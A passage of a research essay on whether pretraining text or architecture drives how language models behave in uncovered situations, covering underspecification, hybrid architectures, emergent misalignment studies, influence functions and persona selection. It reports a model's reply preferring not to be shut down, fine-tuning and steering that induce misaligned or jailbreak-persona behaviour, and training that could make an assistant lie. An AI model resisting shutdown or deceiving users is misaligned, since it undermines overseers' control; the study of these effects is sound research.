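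D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image model with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on distorted ones.

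Broad pretraining helped only in part. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from a single checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. The spread across copies fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images, but on images with reduced contrast it was 1.9 points, more than twice that of the smaller model. Random seeds are still a problem in medical imaging, where *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes requiring stronger evidence for claims that one model is better than another.

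These experiments count against step 5 of the objection, which infers from good behaviour in a new case that pretraining and architecture had already favoured the good rule. All 100 copies of BERT had the same pretraining and architecture, yet some got most of the swapped sentences right and others got none. Whatever preference they started with was too weak to determine the result, which depended on chance. A model can therefore behave well in an uncovered situation even if neither the pretraining data nor the architecture made that likely.

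It is unclear how far this applies to current assistants. BERT was tiny by present standards, and post-training a chatbot does not normally require a new output layer. Even the BERT models performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of test sentence. But the order of the training examples still varies, and in reinforcement learning the model's answers do too. Chance may also affect conduct, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became more misaligned in only one of their two training runs.

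### Where the design shows

Architecture has a clear effect when the new situation is a longer version of a familiar one. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes training models on inputs of 8 to 32 items and testing them on inputs of up to 256. Earlier research found that success on such tests depends strongly on the architecture, especially the positional encoding, which is how a network represents the order of tokens. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar dependence for graph problems. Among models that learned to write out their steps, those with no explicit positional encoding generalized best, but after training on graphs of up to 32 nodes, they could only handle graphs of up to about 40.

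Other experiments compare transformers with state-space models and with hybrids of the two. In *Retrievit* (2026), state-space models were worse than transformers of the same size at retrieving a sequence from earlier in the text, and some hybrids outperformed both. Hybrids also did best in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), on longer inputs and on most tests where the mix of symbols differed from training. All of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks.

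The closest large comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), by Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They took the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size memory much as Mamba does. They trained this hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe as Olmo 3. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer.

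If architecture didn't affect how loss translates into skill, those two savings should be about equal. The larger saving on exam questions suggests that the hybrid was already ahead on them when the two models had equal loss. That would depart slightly from the finding of *LLMs on the Line*, but it rests on one pair of runs. The hybrid's lead was clearer on long texts. On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the transformer scored 70.9 and the hybrid 76.9 when the researchers extended both to long inputs in the same way. The hybrid scored 85.0 when they extended it by another method.

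In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the same two models one token at a time. The hybrid's advantage was largest on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and nearly vanished on repeated phrases. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role or attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets correctly.

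In Dana's case, to follow the rule about access, the agent has to remember that the password belongs to Dana, perhaps thousands of tokens after reading her message. Two agents that learned the same rule from the same text might still act differently because one loses track of the owner. This is a guess about how architecture could affect behaviour, and the comparison of the two Olmo models did not test it.

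### One network, different data

The reverse experiment keeps the architecture and changes the data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) does this with small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from a few examples in the prompt. Each problem corresponds to a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and pretraining covered only a cap around one pole. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, models did well only on problems inside it. With wider caps, they also solved problems from the rest of the sphere. So a broad enough corpus can determine what a model does in situations the corpus does not contain.

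Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how data affect the spread of bad behaviour. Their ordinary-language data cover three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned open models on harmful answers from one combination of subject and task, then tested them on all 12. Harmful behaviour spread more easily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject.

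If good conduct spreads the same way, the chat refusals may do little for Dana's case, which has the same subject but a different task. However, repairing the damage depended little on the task. Fine-tuning on good answers from most of the combinations reduced misbehaviour almost to zero, whichever combination had caused it. The models had already been through safety training, so this may show only that restoring good conduct is easier than teaching it for the first time.

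#### An artificial language

Askin and colleagues could not change the pretraining of published models, so they invented a language and trained small networks on it from scratch. A prompt in this language is a task label followed by three to six "steps". Each step stands for an idea and has its own small grammar, which produces a different string of tokens each time, as people can phrase an idea in several ways. The domain determines which steps occur and which steps can follow each one. The task determines which steps the model must give as its answer.

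Every task has two valid answers. In one task, for example, the model can give either the last step or the first. The training then imitates the history of an assistant:

1. In pretraining, the network usually sees both kinds of answer in every domain and task.
2. In alignment training, it learns to give the first kind everywhere.
3. In misalignment training, it gets a few updates (ten or fewer) towards the second kind, in one domain and one task.

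"Misaligned" here means only that the network gives the answer that alignment training discouraged. Neither answer is harmful, so the experiment tests how far a change spreads and doesn't address what makes conduct bad.

Task similarity had the largest effect. In one case, the researchers misaligned a task about repeated steps in only one domain, and the rate of second-kind answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. The rate rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent steps, and hardly changed on a task about which step forms a majority. When the researchers used a larger version of the language to vary task and domain similarity by degrees, both mattered, but task similarity mattered more.

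Across six tasks, the better the aligned network had learned a task, the more second-kind answers it gave in other domains after being misaligned in one. This was partly because hard tasks were harder to misalign, and the pattern was weaker once the researchers accounted for that. They suggest that a network solves a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing that computation affects its answers in every domain. The result is tentative because it rests on only six tasks.

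The last experiment bears most directly on premise 4. The researchers pretrained four networks with different shares of second-kind answers, from 32.5% to 100%, and gave all four the same alignment and misalignment training. When they misaligned the easiest task, second-kind answers appeared in 15% to 18% of cases elsewhere, whatever the pretraining share. When they misaligned the hardest task, the rate elsewhere rose from about 7% with the lowest share to about 15% with the highest. These rates were 20% and 37% of the corresponding rates in the combination they had misaligned.

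So the pretraining mix still affected behaviour after identical alignment training, but only on the hard task. The researchers trained only one network for each share, though, and the experiments on seeds show how misleading single runs can be. They also appear to report raw rates of second-kind answers, without subtracting each network's rate before misalignment. Some of the increase may therefore come from pretraining habits that alignment training never removed, and not from a wider spread of the later damage. In either case, the pretraining data would have affected behaviour. Askin and colleagues say that repeating the experiment in natural language would take too much computing power, and that whether the pattern holds there is an open question.

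### Why the shares do not add up

A bias often cannot be divided into a share from the data and a share from the architecture, because the effect of each depends on the other. For example, a network that ignores word order must treat "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" as the same sentence, and it cannot learn the difference from any corpus. A network that does represent word order still needs text to learn what visiting is.

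Real architectures also have limits of this kind. Li and Merrill describe a theoretical result about tracking the values of variables as a program repeatedly swaps them. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the general version of this problem, unless two classes of computation that most theorists believe to be different are the same. Some recurrent networks can solve it. The training method matters too, because many parameter settings fit the text and the method affects which one a network ends up with. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually growing a network from a smaller one changed how its loss translated into accuracy on tasks.

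A second difficulty is that nearly all large models have similar designs. Most are transformers, the main alternatives usually keep some attention layers, and developers train them with similar optimizers. Suppose there are two equally common corpora and two equally common designs, and that switching corpora changes an agent's chance of asking about Dana's password by 40 percentage points while switching designs changes it by 2. If these effects add, the data account for 400/401 of the variance between models, or 99.75%. That figure would be the same even if an untried design would change the chance by 60 points. Comparing existing models can therefore explain how they differ without revealing what they have in common. One thing they share is a bias toward simple patterns, which networks have even before training.

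The corpora in *LLMs on the Line* are all large collections of human writing, mostly from the web. Training on a corpus with no stories about machines or betrayal might change a model's behaviour far more than swapping one of these corpora for another.

### What is known about conduct

There is good evidence that, for a fixed architecture, the text a model is trained on before post-training affects its behaviour. The cheese experiment and training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs both showed this in midtraining, and Tice and colleagues have tested it in pretraining. There is no comparable evidence about the effect of architecture.

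Comparisons between model families do not separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining data. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Ministral. The researchers looked for activation directions associated with emergent misalignment in each model, then used them to suppress misalignment in the other models. Directions from Gemma and Qwen worked well in other models, while those from Llama did not, though Llama responded to directions from other models. The researchers describe the families as architecturally distinct, but the families also differ in their corpora and post-training. Architecture, corpora or post-training could explain the differences in the results, and overlap between the corpora could explain the similarities.

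A proper test would pretrain two architectures on the same corpus, give both the same post-training, and run an agentic misalignment evaluation on both, with several seeds for each. Nobody appears to have published one. The two Olmo models come closest, and Merrill and colleagues have already applied much of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid, with some added examples of tool use. But at 7 billion parameters, these models are small compared with those that companies deploy as agents, and the results might not hold for larger models.

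Premise 4 is therefore plausible if limited to the claim that, among the designs now in use, the pretraining text explains most of the differences in what models can do in new situations. We don't know whether it also explains most of the differences in their conduct. For the developer worried about Dana's password, changing the text is still more promising than changing the architecture, because there is evidence that changing the text works. But a single well-behaved agent would not show that the text caused the good behaviour. The developer would need to repeat the post-training with other seeds, which costs far less than repeating the pretraining, and see whether the new copies also ask for permission.

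## Can behaviour in a new situation be traced to particular pretraining documents?

If the pretraining text explains much of what a model does in new situations, developers will want to know which text. Suppose the office agent reaches Dana's message and asks for permission. If developers could identify the documents that led it to ask, they could point to the source of implicit coverage much as they can point to alignment data. They could then add similar text, or remove text that makes asking less likely.

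Researchers call this kind of search "training data attribution". They try to estimate what the model would have done if it had never seen a particular document.

### Leaving one document out

The direct way to test whether a document affected a model's behaviour is to delete the document, repeat the whole training and compare the two models. Testing every document in a corpus of three billion this way would take three billion pretraining runs. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model, without retraining. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the estimate roughly as follows.

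1. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over *N* documents. Call the result θ₀.
2. Give one document *z* some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes the average loss plus ε times the loss on *z*. The best parameters now depend on ε. With ε = 0 they are θ₀, and with ε = −1/*N* the document drops out.
3. At a minimum, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to every parameter) is zero. When ε changes slightly, the parameters must shift to keep it at zero, which requires *H* × dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0. Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the average loss curves around θ₀.
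4. It follows that dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
5. Let *f* measure some behaviour, such as the log-probability that the agent asks for permission. Multiplying the shift in the parameters by the gradient of *f* gives the effect on the behaviour. Removing *z* means setting ε = −1/*N*, so

change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

A small example shows how good the estimate is. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(θ − *x*)² on each number *x*. The best θ is the mean, 4. At that θ, the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so *H* = 1 and dθ/dε = 6. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −¼, so the estimated change in θ is −1.5, which gives a new mean of 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

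The estimate has the right direction but only three quarters of the right size, because it follows a straight line from ε = 0 while the true path, θ = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), is curved. With a million numbers instead of four, removing one would require an ε so close to 0 that the line and the curve would almost coincide.

### From four numbers to billions of parameters

For a large language model, the Hessian is too big to store, let alone invert. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and many different parameter settings may fit the text equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse.

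Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible for large models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix, treated the network's layers as independent, and approximated each layer's part of the matrix by combining much smaller matrices. They also added a small constant to ensure that the matrix could be inverted. With these changes, the score now estimates how the finished model would respond to slightly more weight on a document while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. A model trained from scratch without the document might differ in other ways.

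Even with these shortcuts, researchers have to compute a gradient for every document they rank. Ranking a whole corpus for a single question takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, so they search a sample.

### A request for consent to a shutdown

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would rather go on existing and learning. The researchers looked for the pretraining passages that made this reply more likely.

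For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. Another described a man dying of thirst in a desert. These passages had few words in common with the reply but shared its theme of wanting to go on.

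The fallback hypothesis would predict this kind of result, but each passage contributed very little. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the reply by *e*, or about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight replies whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. In searches of millions of passages, the top 1% is tens of thousands of texts.

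The reply also came from a larger, fine-tuned model, whereas the researchers computed the scores on smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores therefore help explain why a base model could produce such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it instead of a more compliant one.

They found that a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. If this also holds for behaviour, a policy that reads "If you find a password, ask its owner" would have more influence in Dana's case than one that reads "Ask the owner about any password you find".

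### Procedures instead of answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether models reason by retrieving answers from their pretraining data. They gave each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For every question, they ranked five million pretraining documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

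The answer appeared among the most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the five million documents. The most influential documents for these questions included ones that showed how to solve such problems. When the question asked for the slope of a line between two points, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the larger model's top 100 documents for all 20 questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which was rarely true of factual questions.

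On this evidence, the models had learned a method from documents about other numbers that they could apply to many questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that pretraining data may not need to include every case. The objection suggests a hidden stock of examples that match the new cases. The coverage does still come from pretraining, but it may require far fewer documents than the objection seems to assume.

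Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the corpus, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this unlikely, because the documents they found were plainly relevant and because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning. Finally, calculating a slope is a procedure that fits on one line, which may not be true of deciding when to ask a colleague for permission.

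### Checking the scores by retraining

All of this depends on whether the scores identify the right documents. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. It attributes this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

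Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stricter test for pretraining. They removed every sentence they could identify as having a certain property from a corpus, then trained one small model on the full corpus and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, it must have done so from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank them highly. One property was the correct use of words like "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". With the largest corpus, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on these words from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

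They then looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test case, using three versions of the influence estimate:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten that had the property |
|---|---|
| Sentences such as "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Words like "anymore", and word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public texts | 35% |
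| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

For "himself" and "herself", an ordinary text search did far better, scoring 100%. But many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct.

The results for facts are more discouraging. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Deleting the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. If the sentences from which a model learns a capital city are this hard to isolate, those from which it learns discretion will be harder. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, although influence scores are known to vary with the random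 seed.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied indirect evidence for 15 points of English grammar, using five small models trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each point, they set aside the sentences that plainly demonstrated it and identified the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then trained new models without those 60,000 sentences, or without 60,000 random ones of similar length and word frequency. In all, they trained 270 models.

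Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. The effect was also specific, since removing the influential sentences for one point of grammar typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points. Yet most of the influential sentences did not demonstrate the relevant point of grammar. Plain demonstrations made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and at most 34%, even before the researchers set any aside.

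This is good evidence that influence scores can find a group of sentences that affects a particular ability. It doesn't show that any single sentence in the group matters, and Dai and colleagues say that the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The largest losses generally came on points that the models had barely learned. Grammar is also easier to trace than conduct, because linguists have theories about which sentences are relevant to which rules. When an influential document seems unrelated to honesty, nobody has a comparable theory for deciding whether it is noise or a real cause.

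### Matching the words

Another approach takes less compute because it searches the corpus for the words of the answer without using the model's parameters. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for models whose training data are public. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs in the data. It keeps stretches that are long and made of uncommon words, and shows the documents that contain them. The system sorts the data in advance, so it can search all 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

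A user can learn a good deal from these matches. When a model solved a mathematics competition problem, for example, the system found a line of the model's calculation word for word in the post-training data. But Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. If the office agent writes "Could you give me access to this folder?", the corpus may contain that sentence thousands of times, and finding it would not explain why the agent wrote it instead of logging in. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* that an output that generalizes over many sources has no unique source.

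Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked the same 100,000 documents by shared words and by influence for 100 prompts. On one of their models, the two top-100 lists shared an average of 11 documents, more than the roughly 0.1 expected by chance, but the lists were still mostly different. This overlap doesn't show which list is better. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), text search did better than influence methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

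Computing influence for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 GPUs, so Anders and colleagues suggest using text search to pick candidate documents and influence to rank them. For dispositions, the text search could discard the most interesting documents. A search based on the shutdown reply, for example, might well have missed the document about the man in the desert.

### From one answer to a trait

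Both approaches start from a particular answer, but a developer usually cares about a trait that shows up in many answers. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) look for the training examples that made the model's activations point further in a direction that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery, rather than those that made an answer more likely. In the formula, the strength of the activation along that direction replaces *f*.

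In one example, a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy rules. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new method linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

They tested the method on fine-tuning datasets that cause emergent misalignment, made up of equal parts harmful and harmless examples. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. The new method reduced malice more than the other three they compared. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the whole mixture.

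A variant that compares each example's activations with the direction, without computing gradients, was about 20 times as fast as ordinary influence functions. In a test on a real collection of assistant conversations, a model trained on the 5% that the variant rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But the variant sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked unlike the trait, as with wrong solutions to maths problems.

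These are the best results so far for tracing conduct to data, but the data were small fine-tuning sets. Kowal and colleagues took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples with their full method and one minute with their fast one. OLMo 2, one of the models that Liu and colleagues' system covers, was trained on 3.2 billion documents. At those speeds, scoring them all would take about 117 years with the full method and nearly six with the fast one. Many machines could share the work, but a developer would need a strong reason to do it.

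### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect bad conduct with pretraining text. They took four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained one copy of each on harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another copy on good advice about the same subject. They then compared the activations of the two copies using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognize.

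Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to conduct. But in all four models, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to persuade an assistant to ignore its restrictions. It weakened features for refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

The researchers tested which features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answers. They tried 126 features, and 25 made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers. They counted only settings in which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

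| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

Random features, tested for comparison in three of the four models, almost never had this effect. Steering could also reduce misalignment, as when strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. So these features affect behaviour, and they existed before the harmful fine-tuning, though all four models had already been through post-training.

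The makers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public corpus as a proxy to investigate where the features came from. They took one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, and recorded how strongly each document activated each of 23 harmful features. Some of the documents that activated these features most strongly were about dark fictional characters, and many of these came from fan pages. Others dealt with domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described harm as self-defence. The features for sarcasm responded to mocking opinion pieces on many subjects, so they seem to reflect a tone more than a topic.

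The researchers then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment. For each of three features, they took the 1,000 best documents. A language model wrote a matching user prompt for each document and cleaned up the document's formatting, but kept its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably misalign any model. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

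In a second version, a language model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these pairs produced misaligned answers in up to 10.4% of cases, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Under the same settings, pairs inspired by random web documents produced misaligned answers in 4.0% of cases. The documents' subject matter therefore made a difference, but only after a model had rewritten them. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the important change was the question-and-answer format or something about the way language models write.

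One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning adds no new character to the model. It attaches a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant, and a short synthetic answer identifies that character efficiently. A fan page about a villain describes a character the model already knew about, without suggesting that the assistant is a villain. This fits the persona account, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about how the model first learned the character. Showing a thousand documents to a finished assistant is a poor imitation of training on millions during pretraining.

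The matching has a similar weakness. It finds the documents that activate a feature most strongly, which may not be the ones that created it. Someone who learned about wolves from fairy tales will recognize one in a nature documentary, but the documentary didn't teach them what a wolf is. Fine-tuning on the raw documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the matches are relevant to the features. To show that the documents created the features, someone would have to add or remove such documents in pretraining or midtraining, which Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

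### Why a disposition is hard to trace

A disposition may depend on very many documents. Suppose pretraining raised the probability that the agent asks Dana for permission from 10% to 90%. The log-probability would have risen by ln 9, or about 2.2. If each helpful document added 0.0001 to the log-probability and these effects were additive, the change would take about 22,000 documents. The top ten would account for about 0.05% of the change, and deleting them would make no visible difference.

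In practice the scores do not simply add up, so even perfect scores for single items can give the wrong answer for a pair. In the example with four numbers, removing the 10 lowers the mean by 2, and removing the 3 raises it by ⅓. These changes sum to about −1.7, but removing both numbers leaves 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, which is a change of −2.5.

Repetition makes behaviour even harder to trace to particular documents. If a thousand office policies in the corpus give the same advice about passwords, and any fifty would be enough to teach it, deleting one changes nothing, so each policy's exact leave-one-out score is zero. Deleting all of them might still change what the agent does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that redundancy also lowers the performance of attribution methods in controlled tests. Good conduct is probably among the most repeated lessons in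 any large collection of human writing.

Post-training makes behaviour even harder to trace to particular documents. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. traced behaviour only to pretraining data, but the cheese experiment showed that the same documents can have a much weaker effect without the later chats. If a disposition needs both the documents and the chats, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Fine-tuned copies of one model can also follow different rules by chance, so a document might contribute to good behaviour in one copy and not in another.

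### What a developer could learn about Dana's case

With access to the corpus, a developer could check within seconds whether the agent was repeating a text. With much more computing power, they could rank a sample of a few million documents by their influence on the agent's request for permission. The top-ranked documents would probably include something relevant, and might show whether the agent was drawing on security policies or on thrillers. The developer would be wise to use more than one method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

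The developer could not use the list to prove that particular documents caused the behaviour. Dai and colleagues showed by retraining that a group of documents mattered, but their models had only about 67 million parameters, and the experiment took about 5,700 hours of processor time. None of the experiments above removed influential pretraining documents from a model as large as those companies deploy and then checked how it behaved.

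A developer who wants to control the model's behaviour could use the list of influential documents as a source of ideas. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model so far need not be the best ones to train it on next, and that attribution is most useful for explaining why those examples mattered. For example, if the influential documents turned out to give reasons for respecting other people's accounts, the developer could write new documents of that kind for midtraining and test the result.

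Inspection is harder, because tracing has to start from a specific situation, and a developer who has thought of Dana's message could simply test the model on it. But the finding about slope questions suggests that the developer could also compare situations, by ranking the same documents for Dana's password, the door code and the customer's bank login. Similar rankings would be some evidence that one general rule governs all three cases and may extend to others that nobody has listed. If the rankings were unrelated, good behaviour in Dana's case would be a weaker reason to expect it in the other two. None of the studies above has tried this with conduct.

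## How far does training for good character depend on the characters in the corpus?

Two of the passages that Grosse and colleagues found behind a chatbot's plea not to be shut down were about characters who wanted to go on living. In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that characters are the main thing that an assistant's conduct inherits from pretraining. Their theory makes two claims:

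1. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting their words requires some representation of their goals and habits.
2. Post-training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. People who use the finished product mostly deal with this persona, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves.

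Several writers anticipated this idea. Andreas (2022) argued that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote a text, and the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) described the models as simulators. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) compared chatbots to actors playing a role, and nostalgebraist (2025), also pseudonymous, pointed out how loosely the role was originally defined.

If the theory is right, premise 4 of the objection holds for conduct, and the bias that determines what happens in uncovered cases would consist largely of expectations, learned from text, about which traits go together in a person.

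### Traits that come together

The developer worried about Dana's password trains the model to refuse requests for help with break-ins, and hopes that it will also leave other people's accounts alone when nobody has asked it to break in. On the persona selection model, this is a bet on the corpus. If *T* is the trait in the training data and *U* is the one the developer hopes for, the chance of getting *U* as well is roughly

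P(*U* | *T*) = P(*T* and *U*) / P(*T*),

where the probabilities describe the characters that the model can simulate before post-training. Some invented figures show how the bet can turn out:

| Trait in the training data | Trait the developer hopes for | Characters with the second trait, out of all | Out of those with the first trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with break-ins | Leaves other people's accounts alone | 60% | 90% |
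| Refuses to help with break-ins | Is at ease with being shut down | 5% | 5% |
| Never gives up on a task | Stops when told to | 50% | 20% |

In the first row, training on refusals also teaches the second trait because the two usually appear together in the text. In the second row, the two are unrelated, so training on refusals doesn't help. In the third, training for persistence makes the model less likely to stop when told to.

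A developer can add examples of the missing trait, but the amount of information they must supply depends on how rare the trait is. Picking out the 90% of refusers who leave accounts alone takes about 0.15 bits, and picking out the 5% who are at ease with shutdown takes about 4.3 bits. If no character combined the two traits, selection could not produce one that did. Post-training would then have to change a character rather than just choose one, which the theory calls refining.

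Training can also instill traits that nobody intended. Suppose a company doesn't want its assistant to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that it receives before a conversation. The company could train it to say either that it can't discuss such instructions or that it doesn't know of any. The second answer is false, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They have a similar worry about training models to deny having emotions, since the network may learn to model the Assistant as having emotions and hiding them.

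### The Assistant among other characters

The theory implies that the Assistant should resemble characters that the network could already simulate. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this on three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the averages differed most.

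That direction was very similar in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants lay towards one end, and fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts lay towards the other. The models' ordinary answers lay almost at the far end of the consultants' side. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant axis", which runs from the average of all the roles to the models' ordinary manner. Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, when told to be an economist, one model normally still described itself as a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

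To find out whether post-training had created this axis, they took it from two finished assistants and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led the models to describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious calling less often. After "I would describe myself as", the models used more words such as "friendly" and "helpful".

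So the base models already associated this direction with helpful people, and post-training seems to have added other associations, such as being an AI. This is good evidence for the theory, though it comes from only two base models. Both also learned from web text collected after chatbots became popular, so part of what they associate with this direction may come from earlier AI assistants rather than human consultants.

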